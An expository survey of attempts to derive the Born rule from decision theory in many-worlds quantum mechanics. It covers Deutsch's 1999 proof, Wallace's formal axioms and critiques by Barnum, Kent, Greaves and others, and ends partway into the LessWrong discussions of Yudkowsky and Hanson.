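# Everettian decision theory from Deutsch and Wallace to LessWrong, 1999–2015

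## Why is probability a problem in many-worlds quantum mechanics, and what did Deutsch prove in 1999?

Everettian decision theory is an attempt to explain probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics by working out how a rational agent would act if that interpretation were true. The physicist David Deutsch began it in 1999, and the philosopher David Wallace later turned his argument into a formal proof. Both aimed to derive the Born rule, the formula that connects the mathematics of quantum theory with experimental results.

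### Amplitudes, branches and bets

Quantum theory describes a physical system by its state. Measuring an electron's spin along a vertical axis always gives "up" or "down", and there is a state for each. The electron can also be in a superposition, which combines the two states and gives each a number called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. An electron with amplitude √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down therefore has a 2/3 probability of being measured as up. Textbooks add this rule as a separate axiom because the Schrödinger equation, which governs how states change, is deterministic and contains no probabilities.

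In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that the Schrödinger equation applies to everything, including measuring devices and observers. Measuring the electron then produces a superposition of two situations. In one, the device reads "up" and the observer sees "up"; in the other, the device reads "down" and the observer sees "down". Nothing picks out either as the real one. A branch is one of the approximately independent, classical-looking histories into which the quantum state divides, and its branch weight is the squared size of its amplitude. Branching also happens outside laboratories. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, credits decoherence theory with showing how approximately classical histories emerge from the Schrödinger equation alone. Everettians agree that the weights exist but disagree about whether to call them probabilities.

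The other ingredient is decision theory. An outcome's utility is a number for how much an agent values it, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 10 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3 has an expected utility of 8, if utility equals the payoff. Rationality here means little more than coherence. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace (2002) describes someone who jumps into an alligator pit as merely unusual. A person is irrational if their preferences run in a circle, such as preferring alligators to snakes, snakes to scorpions and scorpions to alligators.

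Decision theorists can also infer probabilities from choices, by treating the odds at which an agent would bet on an event as the agent's probability for it. A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms are those of someone maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. The axioms usually leave those probabilities open, so two rational people may disagree about how likely a horse is to win a race. Deutsch argued that rational people who know the quantum state must assign the same probabilities to the possible results of measuring an electron.

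### Two problems about probability

If both outcomes happen, it is unclear what the 2/3 is a probability of. In *Everettian Rationality* (2002), Wallace divided this difficulty into two problems. The incoherence problem is how anyone can regard a result as uncertain when every result occurs. The quantitative problem is why the uncertainty, if there is any, should follow the Born rule rather than some other assignment of numbers to branches.

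The incoherence problem arises because an observer who knows the state and the Schrödinger equation already knows everything that will happen. Saunders offers several ways to find some uncertainty. If a person is a whole history stretching into the future, she does not know which history is hers. If a person exists only at a moment, she can shut her eyes during the measurement. Afterwards there are two observers, one in each branch, and neither knows which she is. His weakest answer is only that a sensible agent behaves much as she would if she did not know what was coming, insuring against the bad branches because no single preparation suits them all.

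None of these answers supplies a number. The simple description of the electron has one "up" branch and one "down" branch, so a newcomer might well expect each to have probability 1/2. Everett's argument for the weights was statistical. After N repetitions of the experiment there are 2^N branches, one for each sequence of results, and the combined weight of the branches with the wrong frequencies shrinks exponentially as N grows. But those branches still exist. As Wallace observed in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005), ignoring them because their weight is low assumes that weight has something to do with probability, which is the point at issue. Attempts to define ordinary probability by frequency have the same problem, since a fair coin can land heads a thousand times running. Wallace called this cold comfort, because sharing a flaw with other theories does not make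 a theory of probability coherent.

### Deutsch's proof

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, took a different route. He imagined a player who knows the quantum state ψ of a system and believes all of quantum theory except the Born rule. Someone is about to measure a quantity X on the system and will pay the player an amount of utility equal to the result. The value of this game, written V[ψ], is the guaranteed payoff that the player would consider exactly as good as playing. Deutsch set out to prove that

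V[ψ] = ⟨ψ|X|ψ⟩.

The right-hand side is physicists' shorthand for the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by the squared size of its amplitude. A player whose valuations fit the equation bets as if he were maximising expected utility with probabilities given by the Born rule.

Deutsch assumed four things about the player. His preferences are transitive, so if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C. His utilities add, so he is indifferent between two separate payoffs and a single payoff equal to their sum. (Money does not strictly behave like this, so Deutsch measured payoffs in utility.) Under the principle of substitutability, replacing a game inside a larger game with another of equal value leaves the value of the larger game unchanged. Under the zero-sum rule, if one player's gain is always the other's loss, the values of the two roles add up to zero. Deutsch conceded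 that these are substantive assumptions and that physics alone could never settle what is rational, but he insisted that none of them refers to probability.

Now let the two possible payoffs be 10 and 4, with equal amplitudes, and call the unknown value of the game V. If the player must also hand over 14 whatever happens, the payoffs become −4 and −10, and because utilities add, the game is worth V − 14 to him. The banker in the original game pays out whatever the player wins, so the banker's payoffs are −10 and −4, and by the zero-sum rule his role is worth −V. Both games offer −4 and −10 at equal amplitudes. Deutsch treated them as the same game, so V − 14 = −V and V = 7.

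That is the average of 10 and 4, the value the game would have if each outcome had a probability of one half. Deutsch called the result "pivotal" because he had derived the value of an indeterminate game from the values of determinate ones.

The result extends easily to four outcomes of equal amplitude, because a two-way game whose prizes are themselves two-way games has four outcomes, and substitutability makes its value their average. For three outcomes, suppose a game pays 11, 9 or 4, at equal amplitudes, and has an unknown value v. Adding a fourth outcome that has the same amplitude and pays v produces a game worth (11 + 9 + 4 + v)/4, by the result for four outcomes. But this enlarged game leads either to the original game, which is worth v, or to a payoff of v, so it must also be worth v. The two values are equal only if v = 8.

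Those payoffs settle the case of the electron with weights 2/3 and 1/3. Let "up" pay 10 and "down" pay 4. Deutsch adds an auxiliary system whose state depends on the first result. If the result is "up", the auxiliary system goes into an equal superposition of two states with the values +1 and −1. If it is "down", the system goes into a single state with the value 0. The player receives the auxiliary value as an extra payoff. This side game is worth nothing to him after either result, so adding it leaves the value of the original game unchanged. The combined payoffs are 11, 9 and 4, and their amplitudes are equal because the amplitude √(2/3) for "up" has split into two parts of √(1/3) each. "Up" therefore counts twice as much as "down", and the value of the game is 8, which equals (10 + 10 + 4)/3, the expected utility under the Born rule.

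The same method works for any rational weights. For irrational weights, Deutsch bounded the game's value between the values of slightly better and slightly worse games with rational weights. Complex phases don't affect the value because rotating a component's phase after the measurement changes no payoff, and rotating it beforehand leads to the same final state.

### What Deutsch thought he had shown

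For Deutsch, the Born rule means that a rational player bets in this way. He described his result as "deriving a 'tends to' from a 'does'", by analogy with deriving an ought from an is. The player makes every decision as if measurement outcomes were random, but if asked whether random processes occur, he "will certainly reply 'no'", because he believes that the quantum state evolves deterministically. The value of 7 in the first game is the price at which he estimates he would break even, not a payoff he literally expects, since only 10 and 4 are possible.

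Whether acting as if the Born rule were true amounts to its being true depends on one's philosophy. The physicist Sean Carroll, who retold the proof in Preposterous Universe's *Quantum Mechanics and Decision Theory*, thought it did, citing his sympathy with pragmatism. Brown and Ben Porath (2020) point out in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* that Deutsch and Wallace appear to disagree about what the theorem means. Wallace reads the proof as showing that objective probability is branch weight, and places it in the tradition that defines probability through an agent's preferences. He reports that Deutsch dislikes having the proof placed in that tradition, because Deutsch is deeply sceptical that subjective probability makes sense at all.

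### The hidden assumption

Barnum, Caves and colleagues replied quickly with *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, submitted in July 1999 and published by the Royal Society the following May. They raised two objections to the derivation and offered an alternative.

Their more general complaint was that Deutsch had not kept probability out of his assumptions. Anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy the standard axioms, including completeness and transitivity, already behaves as if assigning probabilities. This is a representation theorem of classical decision theory and does not depend on quantum mechanics.

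The more damaging complaint concerned the step from V − 14 = −V to V = 7. Deutsch labelled each quantum state by its payoff, so his notation did not show which physical result produced which payoff. Suppose that "up" pays 10 and "down" pays 4. Once the player has handed over 14, "up" pays −4 and "down" pays −10. In the banker's game, "up" pays −10 and "down" pays −4. The two games attach the same payoffs to opposite results, so Deutsch needed a further premise, that swapping the payoffs between two results of equal amplitude does not change the game's value.

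Barnum and colleagues showed that Deutsch's stated rules do not imply that the swapped game has the same value as the original. If "up" always occurred, the original game would be worth 10 and the swapped game 4. Additivity and the zero-sum rule require only that the two values sum to 14, so they allow this even though neither game is worth 7. Barnum and colleagues argued that assuming the swap is harmless means applying Laplace's Principle of Insufficient Reason, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives that one has no grounds to tell apart. The assumption also presupposes that amplitudes bear on probability. They saw no reason, at this stage of the argument, why a player who may assume that a swap is harmless when the amplitudes are equal may not also assume it when they are unequal. In that case every outcome with a non-zero amplitude would count the same, and the electron game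 with weights 2/3 and 1/3 would be worth 7 instead of 8.

They believed that this rival rule satisfies all of Deutsch's axioms, but admitted that they could not be sure without a precise formulation of substitutability. Deutsch's auxiliary system casts doubt on that belief. The equal-count rule values the side bet at nothing, yet it gives 7 for the plain game and 8 for the game with the side bet. A defender of the rule has to say that the two procedures are different games and that a player may care which one he is in.

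*Quantum probability from decision theory?* (2000) recommends replacing Deutsch's proof with a theorem that the mathematician Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. Suppose that every possible measurement result has a number between 0 and 1, and that the numbers for each complete set of mutually exclusive results add up to 1. Suppose also that a result's number does not depend on which other results the measurement could have had, which is called non-contextuality. Gleason proved that, for systems with more than two independent states, the numbers must then follow the Born rule for some quantum state. The published abstract presents this as a compelling derivation that relies on fewer assumptions than Deutsch's. Brown and Ben Porath point out that non-contextuality is itself an assumption and that the theorem fails for two-state systems such as a single spin.

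In *Deutsch on quantum decision theory* (2003), the philosopher Peter Lewis objected that the derivation "begs the question". As Wallace describes the objection, two choices can give a reward the same total weight and still produce very different patterns of branches, and Lewis saw nothing in decision theory that obliges an agent to be indifferent between them. If Lewis is right, a proof that relies on this indifference presupposes that weight is what matters. By 2005, in *Probability in Everettian quantum mechanics*, Lewis was arguing instead that Deutsch's argument admits counterexamples.

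### Wallace's reply and measurement neutrality

In *Everettian Rationality* (2003), Wallace conceded the general complaint that Deutsch could not claim to have derived the concept of probability, or the existence of uncertainty, since his axioms apply only to an agent who is already uncertain. The proof addresses the quantitative problem and leaves the incoherence problem to other arguments. On the missing premise, however, Wallace thought that Deutsch's critics had misread the setting. They treated measurement as primitive, an event at which the ordinary dynamics stops and some rule selects a result, which leaves a theorist free to propose a rule other than Born's. Deutsch was tacitly assuming the Everett interpretation, in which a measurement is an ordinary physical process governed by the Schrödinger equation and there is no room for an extra rule. As evidence, Wallace cited the passage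 in which the player denies that random processes occur.

This matters because the same physical process can be described in more than one way. Wallace gives the example of a magnetic field that rotates a particle's spin before the particle reaches a detector. A physicist can count the rotation as the last stage of preparing the particle or as the first stage of measuring it, and the choice is a matter of convention.

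The same idea supplies the missing justification for the swap. Suppose an electron has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down", and a device exchanges the two just before the detector, which pays the player 10 for "up" and 4 for "down". If the device is counted as part of the measurement, the player gets 4 for an electron that started as "up" and 10 for one that started as "down", which is the swapped game. If it is counted as part of the preparation, it exchanges two equal components and leaves the state unchanged, so this is the original game. Both descriptions fit the same physical process, so a player who cares about what physically happens must value the two games equally. With unequal amplitudes, the exchange would change the state and the argument would fail. This answers the suggestion that the swap is no better justified for equal amplitudes than for unequal ones.

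The example covers only one way of playing each game, with the exchanging device in place, while Deutsch's conclusion covers every way of playing them. To close this gap, Wallace identified an assumption that he called measurement neutrality. Under this assumption, a rational agent is indifferent between two physical procedures whenever both count as measuring the same quantity on the same state with the same payoffs, regardless of how the apparatus works inside.

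Wallace gave two examples to show that this is not trivial, even though it looks that way. One is the de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which particles have definite positions in addition to the quantum state. The state can be symmetrical between left and right while the particle is on the left. Two procedures with the same state may then differ in where the particle is, which gives the agent a good reason to prefer one of them. Deutsch's proof therefore does not apply to that theory.

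His other example stays within the Everett interpretation. Two devices measure the same spin, and the agent wins on "up". One device produces a single branch for each result. In the other, an "up" result triggers a quantum randomiser, which produces a trillion "up" branches alongside the one "down" branch. An agent who gives every branch equal probability, whatever its weight, expects even odds from the first device and near-certain victory from the second. Measurement neutrality does not allow the agent to treat the two devices differently. Lewis's objection is therefore aimed at this assumption, which rules out exactly those agents who care about the pattern of branches.

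In defence, Wallace argued that an agent facing a measurement should expect to see one result and be uncertain which, so that to the agent, branching looks like the textbook collapse of a superposition to a single outcome. Measuring devices produce this apparent collapse by magnifying a microscopic superposition to everyday scale. Every measuring device does this by definition, and Wallace argued that no other feature of a device could rationally affect the odds.

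He ended with four premises, all of which he thought necessary: the Everett interpretation is correct, agents may treat branching as uncertain, Deutsch's decision-theoretic axioms hold, and measurement neutrality holds. He considered all four reasonable but acknowledged that they were not weak. He noted that under the axioms alone, a rational agent would stake a home on a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize the size of Europe's economy, so he restricted the axioms to small stakes.

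Two years later Wallace was less comfortable with the fourth, measurement neutrality. Physicists think that the state and the observable are all one needs to know about a measurement largely because the Born rule makes the statistics depend on nothing else. Wallace admitted that this justification is "in danger of circularity" when the Born rule is what one hopes to prove. He thought his own defence worked only for those who accept that branching involves uncertainty. He saw no defence for Everettians who reject that view, and he began to look for an argument that didn't need measurement neutrality.

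## How did Wallace strengthen the proof, and which objections survive?

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009, in print 2010), Wallace stopped assuming measurement neutrality and derived it instead. He started from ten axioms, four about which acts are available to an agent and six about the agent's preferences.

### From preferences to probabilities

A classical representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms acts on some set of probabilities, but those probabilities need not be sensible. Someone who is 99% confident that an ordinary-looking coin will land heads violates none of the axioms. Most decision theorists therefore add the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which a person who knows that an event has chance p should be confident in it to degree p. Wallace pointed out that they simply postulate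 this rule. He wanted to prove its counterpart for branch weights from axioms that only one set of probabilities could satisfy.

Wallace's agent believes the Everett interpretation and knows the quantum state. Preparing a system, measuring it and paying out the winnings are all physical processes, so he treats them together as a single act. A reward is whatever the agent cares about in a branch. Physically different branches can carry the same reward, since someone who receives a million dollars probably doesn't care what colour the cheque is.

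The agent can choose an act that gives a particular reward to all of their successors, the later versions of them in the various branches. The agent can also split a branch into new branches with any weights they like, and if an act is available, so are all acts sufficiently close to it. Under the remaining availability axiom, erasure, the successors in two branches with the same reward but different histories can each act so that both branches end up in exactly the same physical state. Wallace has in mind someone who collects the payment and throws the apparatus away without recording the result.

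The axioms about preferences are these:

- Ordering: the agent ranks any two available acts, possibly as equal, and the rankings are transitive.
- Diachronic consistency: if the successors in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, the agent already prefers it before the branching.
- Microstate indifference: the agent does not care about microscopic details that make no difference to the large-scale state of a branch.
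- Branching indifference: the agent does not care about extra branching that leaves every successor's reward unchanged.
- State supervenience: the agent's preferences depend only on the physical states that the acts produce, however anyone describes the acts.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either does not alter the preference.

### The erasure argument

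Suppose an electron has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down". Bet A pays on "up" and bet B pays the same reward on "down". They produce different states:

A: √(1/2) |up, paid⟩ + √(1/2) |down, unpaid⟩

B: √(1/2) |down, paid⟩ + √(1/2) |up, unpaid⟩

Now let the successors erase every record of the electron's spin. Whichever bet the agent took, the result is

√(1/2) |blank, paid⟩ + √(1/2) |blank, unpaid⟩.

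State supervenience implies that the agent is indifferent between A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure. The agent's successors do not mind the erasure, because it changes nobody's reward and they do not care about any extra branching it causes. By diachronic consistency, the original agent does not mind it either, so A is as good as A with erasure, and B is as good as B with erasure. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between bets A and B.

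With unequal amplitudes, the states after erasure would differ, because the paid branch would have a larger amplitude under one bet than under the other. Wallace therefore splits the heavier branch, as Deutsch had done. For example, one bet might pay on "up", which has weight 2/3, and another on two of three outcomes that have weight 1/3 each. A successor who wins the first bet can make a further measurement that splits the winning branch into two equal parts. Both bets then produce two paid branches and one unpaid branch, all of weight 1/3, and the erasure argument applies.

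Generalising these steps, Wallace proved that an agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give each reward the same total weight. He then used weights to measure utility. If the best reward has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a reward in between has utility 0.7 when the agent would exchange it for an act that yields the best reward with weight 0.7 and the worst with weight 0.3. The full theorem states that, for any agent who obeys the axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers act U to act V exactly when

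Σ w(r|U) u(r) > Σ w(r|V) u(r),

where w(r|U) is the total weight of the branches in which U yields reward r. This is the rule of maximising expected utility, with branch weights as the probabilities. Measurement neutrality follows because two devices that measure the same quantity on the same state, with the same payoffs, give each reward the same weight.

The 2009 proof covers only agents who are certain that the Everett interpretation is true. Wallace's book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) includes what he calls an "Everettian epistemic theorem" for agents who are unsure. March explains in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?* that Wallace adds some axioms from classical decision theory and proves that such an agent has ordinary degrees of belief and revises them by Bayes's rule. Supposing that the Everett interpretation is true and the state is ψ, the agent's confidence in an event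 equals the weight of the branches in which it happens. This extension let Wallace discuss scientific evidence as well as betting.

### Why not count branches?

The obvious rival to the Born rule is branch counting, which gives every branch the same probability. Suppose a bet pays +10 in one branch and −12 in another of equal weight. An agent who counts branches values it at (10 − 12)/2 = −1 and declines. Now suppose the agent's successor in the winning branch will make another two-way measurement that changes no one's reward. There will be two winning branches and one losing branch, so the same agent values the bet at (10 + 10 − 12)/3 ≈ +2.67 and accepts. Under the Born rule, the winning branches have weight 1/4 each, and the bet is still worth 10/4 + 10/4 − 12/2 = −1.

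The winner has no reason to care about the extra measurement, but the person placing the bet would pay to have it made. Branch counting therefore cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency. A branch counter could reject branching indifference on the grounds that the number of successors matters in itself.

Wallace also argues that there is no definite number of branches. Greaves (2003) gives three reasons in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Decoherence picks out branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing up the quantum state can change their number enormously while barely affecting the total weight of each outcome. The number also depends on how finely we describe the world. Finally, branching doesn't happen in separate steps, since many of the interactions that cause it involve continuous quantities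 such as position. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, adds that 100 branches at one scale may become 10,000 at a smaller one, and that there is no reason to expect even the ratios between branch numbers to stay stable.

A branch counter might still treat equal counting as an ideal that nobody can achieve. Wallace compares this to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing a person does could bring that goal closer, so other preferences must be guiding their choices. The comparison appears in *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse.

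Saunders has since revived branch counting in a new form, which divides the state into branches of equal amplitude and gives them equal probabilities. This avoids the conflict with the Born rule, but *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that the choice of equal amplitudes follows neither from Saunders's frequency-based view of probability nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *One world versus many* (2009) that the vagueness of branches is a problem for Wallace's proof. If branches are only approximately defined, so are their weights. The weight of "up" may be defined only to within some tiny margin. When two acts have nearly equal value, which one is better may then depend on an arbitrary choice about where to draw the boundaries between branches. But the Ordering axiom requires a definite ranking of every pair of acts. Kent considered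 weakening the axiom to an approximate ranking but saw no obvious way to define one.

Vagueness in branch weight is less serious than vagueness in branch count, because a tiny uncertainty in weight affects only close decisions, while an undefined count leaves a branch counter without guidance on almost any bet. Kent's objection still shows that Wallace's exact theorem describes an idealised model, and that applying it to real branches needs a separate argument.

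### Other things an agent might care about

The philosopher David Albert proposed a rival rule that requires no counting. Under his "fatness" rule, the agent multiplies each branch's weight by his body mass in that branch, because "there is more of him" where he is heavier. Albert meant the rule as a joke, but used it to show that the Born rule is not the only possible strategy. Wallace replies that the fatness rule violates diachronic consistency. Albert's agent does not mind whether he diets, but before a bet he wants his successors to gain weight if they win and slim down if they lose, so he would have a motive to hire minders to force diets on successors who don't want them.

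The reply holds only if the axiom does. Wallace admits that it may be callous, but is not irrational, to make a copy of oneself, send him to do an unpleasant job and prevent him from shirking. He argues that agents in an Everettian universe cannot live like this all the time, because they branch trillions of times a second and could not act at all if their successors routinely worked against their plans.

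Kent finds this unconvincing because people's values change in ordinary life too, so they constantly violate strict diachronic consistency. Someone might also want one successor to be a king and another a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would rather be king. The philosopher Adam Elga had earlier suggested a similar case, in which a student would like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace answers that if the student doing history would switch to physics given the chance, the original preference is diachronically inconsistent. If he would not switch, he values doing history as the result of the branching more than doing physics contrary to that result, and the two can count as different rewards in the theorem.

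Kent offers a more practical rival rule, in which the agent picks the act with the best outcome at a fixed percentile by weight, such as the median. Unlike an agent who maximises expected utility, this one can ignore catastrophes of very low weight. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰ lowers an act's expected utility by 100,000, which would swamp most everyday considerations. The rule violates continuity and diachronic consistency. Kent gives the example of someone paid by the second to stand in a dangerous radiation field, who might accept each further second but refuse a whole hour. He still considers the rule defensible for separate, one-off decisions. Wallace argues persuasively for diachronic consistency as a general policy, but his proof requires it to hold without exception.

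The philosopher Huw Price objects that an agent with many successors resembles a ruler with many subjects, who should not let one suffer badly so that the others can prosper. Wallace replies that the agent's utility function can accommodate much of this concern by making bad outcomes count for more. If Price means that no gain could justify a dire punishment, however low the weight of the branch in which it happens, his view violates continuity. Wallace concedes that this violation matters little, because continuity mainly excludes infinite utilities and the Born rule could be extended to include them.

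A concern for equality itself is harder to accommodate, because a utility function assigns a value to each successor's reward separately. An agent might prefer giving both successors a reward of 4 to giving one 4 and the other 10. The first successor gets 4 either way and the second would prefer 10, so the agent violates diachronic consistency. As with Albert's rule, the dispute is over whether the agent must defer to what each successor wants.

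Wallace uses state supervenience against two other rivals. The first is an agent who applies the Born rule to a quantum state other than the real one. This agent can value the same physical result differently depending on which act produced it. The second is an agent who gives a measurement result different probabilities depending on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. The experimenter's interests partly determine what counts as being measured, so this agent may value a single physical process differently under two descriptions.

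### Caring without uncertainty

Greaves accepts the Born rule but doubts that the original proof could compel anyone else to accept it. She rejects Wallace's earlier view that a person awaiting a measurement can be uncertain about the result. In her view Alice, who knows the quantum state and is about to measure a spin, has nothing to be uncertain about. Greaves argues that decision theory still applies, because Alice has the same reasons to care about all her successors as anyone has to care about a single future self. The numbers in the theorem are then a caring measure, describing how much Alice cares about each branch and not how likely it is. (Wei Dai later proposed similar weights for possible worlds on LessWrong.)

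Greaves concedes that this makes measurement neutrality harder to justify, because if Alice is dividing her concern among successors, she might well care how many of them the device creates. Greaves thinks that insisting on it would beg the question against someone with this preference. She rejects equal concern for every branch only because the branches cannot be counted. She holds that the Born rule is close to a basic principle of rationality, supported by the lack of workable alternatives. On this view, Deutsch's and Wallace's proofs show that the principle is coherent.

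Wallace's 2009 proof partly answers this, since it no longer assumes measurement neutrality. An agent who cares about the number of successors must now reject the axiom of branching indifference, which Wallace defends without appealing to uncertainty. His defence relies on there being no definite number of branches, a claim that Greaves accepts.

### Does betting explain the evidence?

Kent's most far-reaching objection concerns evidence, and it would stand even if every believer in many worlds had to bet by the Born rule. Physicists accept quantum theory because the frequencies they observe match the rule. But in an Everettian universe, some observers see frequencies that do not match. Kent argues that the many-worlds theory cannot explain why anyone should expect to see frequencies that do, and that the data therefore do not support the theory.

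Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold had proposed a way for observers to test branching theories. As March describes it, an agent treats branch weights like chances, assigning "up" the number 2/3 whether a one-world theory gives it a chance of 2/3 or a branching theory gives it a weight of 2/3. The agent then updates on the observed results by Bayes's rule. An agent who sees "up" in about two-thirds of many trials becomes increasingly confident in theories that give it a chance or weight close to 2/3.

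Kent tested this method on imaginary universes. In one, pressing a button replaces the universe with two successors, one showing 0 and the other 1, so N presses produce 2^N branches. The branches have no weights. Inhabitants who mistakenly believe in weights, and who follow Greaves and Myrvold's method, all become confident that the weights match the frequencies in their own branch. They know that other inhabitants have seen different results, but they dismiss those branches as having little weight.

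In another imaginary universe, each result again has one successor, but experiences in the 0 branch are three times as intense as those in the 1 branch. An agent arguably has reason to care three times as much about the 0 branch, which gives weights of 3/4 and 1/4. But after many presses, most inhabitants have seen roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so they infer the wrong weights. Kent concludes that a reason to care more about a branch is not a reason to expect to find oneself in it, and that only a reason for that expectation could explain the evidence.

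Wallace replies that misleading evidence can also arise in a single world. Suppose the British government truthfully announces that it watches one person in ten million, chosen at random. Anyone who discovers they are being watched can reasonably infer that the government is lying, so the five or six people it watches will be misled. In *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (2011), Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud likewise argue that Kent's worries also affect single-world theories. Kent sees a difference, because a single-world observer uses all the results that occurred, while an Everettian observer discounts results that she believes other people have really seen.

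Kent's second example shows that caring about a branch is logically separate from expecting to find oneself in it, so a proof about rational betting does not by itself explain the observed frequencies. The example does not show that most Everettian observers would be misled, because it depends on counting inhabitants, which is not possible in quantum mechanics as Wallace and Greaves understand it.

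### Where the dispute stands

Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued in 2014 that the theorem is redundant for observers whose results fit the Born rule, since they can learn to bet by the rule from experience, and harmful for observers whose results don't fit, since they would do badly to follow the theorem. March replies that the theorem concerns how confident an agent should be, supposing that the Everett interpretation is true and the state is ψ. An observer whose results don't fit the Born rule can doubt that supposition.

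March answers the charge of redundancy by arguing that scientists need to know which theories their data support, as well as how to bet. An agent using Greaves and Myrvold's method can infer that the weights are close to the observed frequencies, but these weights are degrees of caring, and the method does not establish that they equal squared amplitudes. March argues that without the theorem or a substitute for it, the Everett interpretation makes no statistical predictions, so experimental frequencies cannot count for or against it. She allows that an Everettian could add the Born rule as a separate postulate, but doing so would abandon the aim of adding nothing to the quantum formalism. Her defence identifies degrees of belief with dispositions to choose, so it is unlikely to satisfy Kent, who wants an explanation of what observers should expect to see.

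Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll's 2014 alternative starts from what an observer should expect instead of how she should bet. The observer has already branched but has not yet seen the result, so she does not know which branch she is in. Sebens and Carroll derive the Born rule as the rational way for her to divide her confidence among the branches, using a principle that her confidence should not depend on what happens elsewhere in the environment. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review, notes that the derivation is strictly valid only when the ratios of the amplitudes are square roots of rational numbers. Greaves had already considered using this kind of uncertainty to justify decisions made before the measurement. She thought this could work if rational agents stick to their plans when they learn nothing relevant, but that it obscured the real reason for the choice, which is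 how much the agent cares about each successor.

Recent work has not converged on either approach. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) derives the Born rule as a special case from decision-theoretic postulates that also permit imprecise probabilities. Imprecise probabilities may suit agents who cannot rank every pair of acts, and Kent says none of us can. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) sets aside rational choice and examines which weights remain stable when one divides records of events more finely. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) repeats the objection that Deutsch's 1999 proof contains an unstated probabilistic assumption. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) still lists the justification of the Born rule as an open problem for many worlds.

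Wallace now argues that if quantum mechanics is correct, objective probabilities are branch weights, and philosophers should revise their ideas about probability accordingly. He objects that they usually work backwards, starting with a view of what probability must be and then judging the Everett interpretation by it.

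## How did LessWrong writers understand quantum measure and "reality fluid"?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, in 2009. His 2008 essays on quantum physics were carried over to it. In them he argued firmly for many worlds but called the origin of the Born probabilities a "serious mystery".

In *The Born Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky explained part of the Born rule. Suppose an atom is in a superposition of "left" and "right", and "left" has twice the weight. When a sensor detects the atom and a person reads the sensor, the superposition spreads to both of them. The Schrödinger equation preserves total weight, so the branch in which the person sees "left" also has twice the weight of the branch in which they see "right". Yudkowsky could not explain why the person, who ends up in both branches, should therefore be more likely to see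 "left". He asked, "Here's the map—where's the territory?", because he thought of a probability as partial information about something, and he could not identify what this probability was information about.

It also bothered him that squaring the amplitude is the only non-linear rule in quantum mechanics. In every other respect, two superposed states evolve as the sum of their separate evolutions. He saw how the rule might follow from facts about observers instead of being an extra law. One program could print positive integers encoding the successive states of a conscious being, and a second could print the same integers with minus signs. The two sequences add up to a row of zeros, which a trivial program could print without simulating anyone. Quantum states can cancel in a similar way, so counting observers is also non-linear, because the number of observers in a sum of two states need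 not equal the total for the two states taken separately.

### Mangled worlds

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a theory of this kind, called "mangled worlds". Hanson wanted to recover the Born rule by counting worlds, the method that Wallace rejects. He argued that decoherence never separates branches completely, so stray amplitude from much heavier branches may swamp a branch that becomes light enough. Observers in the lighter branch would then either cease to exist or acquire memories that belong to a heavier world. Hanson proposed to count only the worlds that escape this.

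In a simplified example, someone measures 30 electrons, each with weight 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down". There are 2³⁰ possible sequences of results, and the most common kind has 15 ups, so a plain count of worlds gives the wrong frequency. But each extra "up" doubles a world's weight, and half of the total weight lies in worlds with about 20 ups or more. If mangling destroys every world with fewer than 20 ups, more than half of the surviving worlds have exactly 20, because worlds with more ups are increasingly rare. The survivors average about 69% ups, close to the 67% that the Born rule predicts, and the gap shrinks as the number of electrons grows. If mangling destroyed only the worlds with fewer than 15 ups, most surviving worlds would still have the wrong frequency.

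The theory therefore needs a cutoff in the right place. Yudkowsky wanted a demonstration from first principles that mangling happens and that the cutoff falls near this point. He also worried about the theory's prediction that observers should find themselves in a world where very little decoherence has happened. Hanson agreed that nobody knew whether this was true. Yudkowsky gave the theory less than a 50% chance of being right, and Hanson, replying in the comments, gave "something like" it a chance of a quarter or a third.

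Yudkowsky liked Hanson's theory because it added nothing to the physics. Once the whole quantum state was worked out, the theory needed no further assumption that squared amplitude is also a "degree of existence". A commenter replied that Hanson needed a similar assumption about the number of worlds. Another thought Wallace had refuted the theory by showing that there is no definite number of worlds. Hanson's answer to this kind of objection is that entropy is also a count of states and depends just as much on how finely one describes a system, yet thermodynamics makes reliable predictions. The comparison helps him only if the ratios between world counts stay stable when the description changes, and Wallace denies that they do.

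### How to win the lottery by copying yourself

If the number of worlds determines what people should expect, another awkward consequence is that they could improve their odds of winning by arranging to split many times whenever they win, as a comment on *The Born Probabilities* mentions. Yudkowsky worked through a version of this trick for computer programs in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009).

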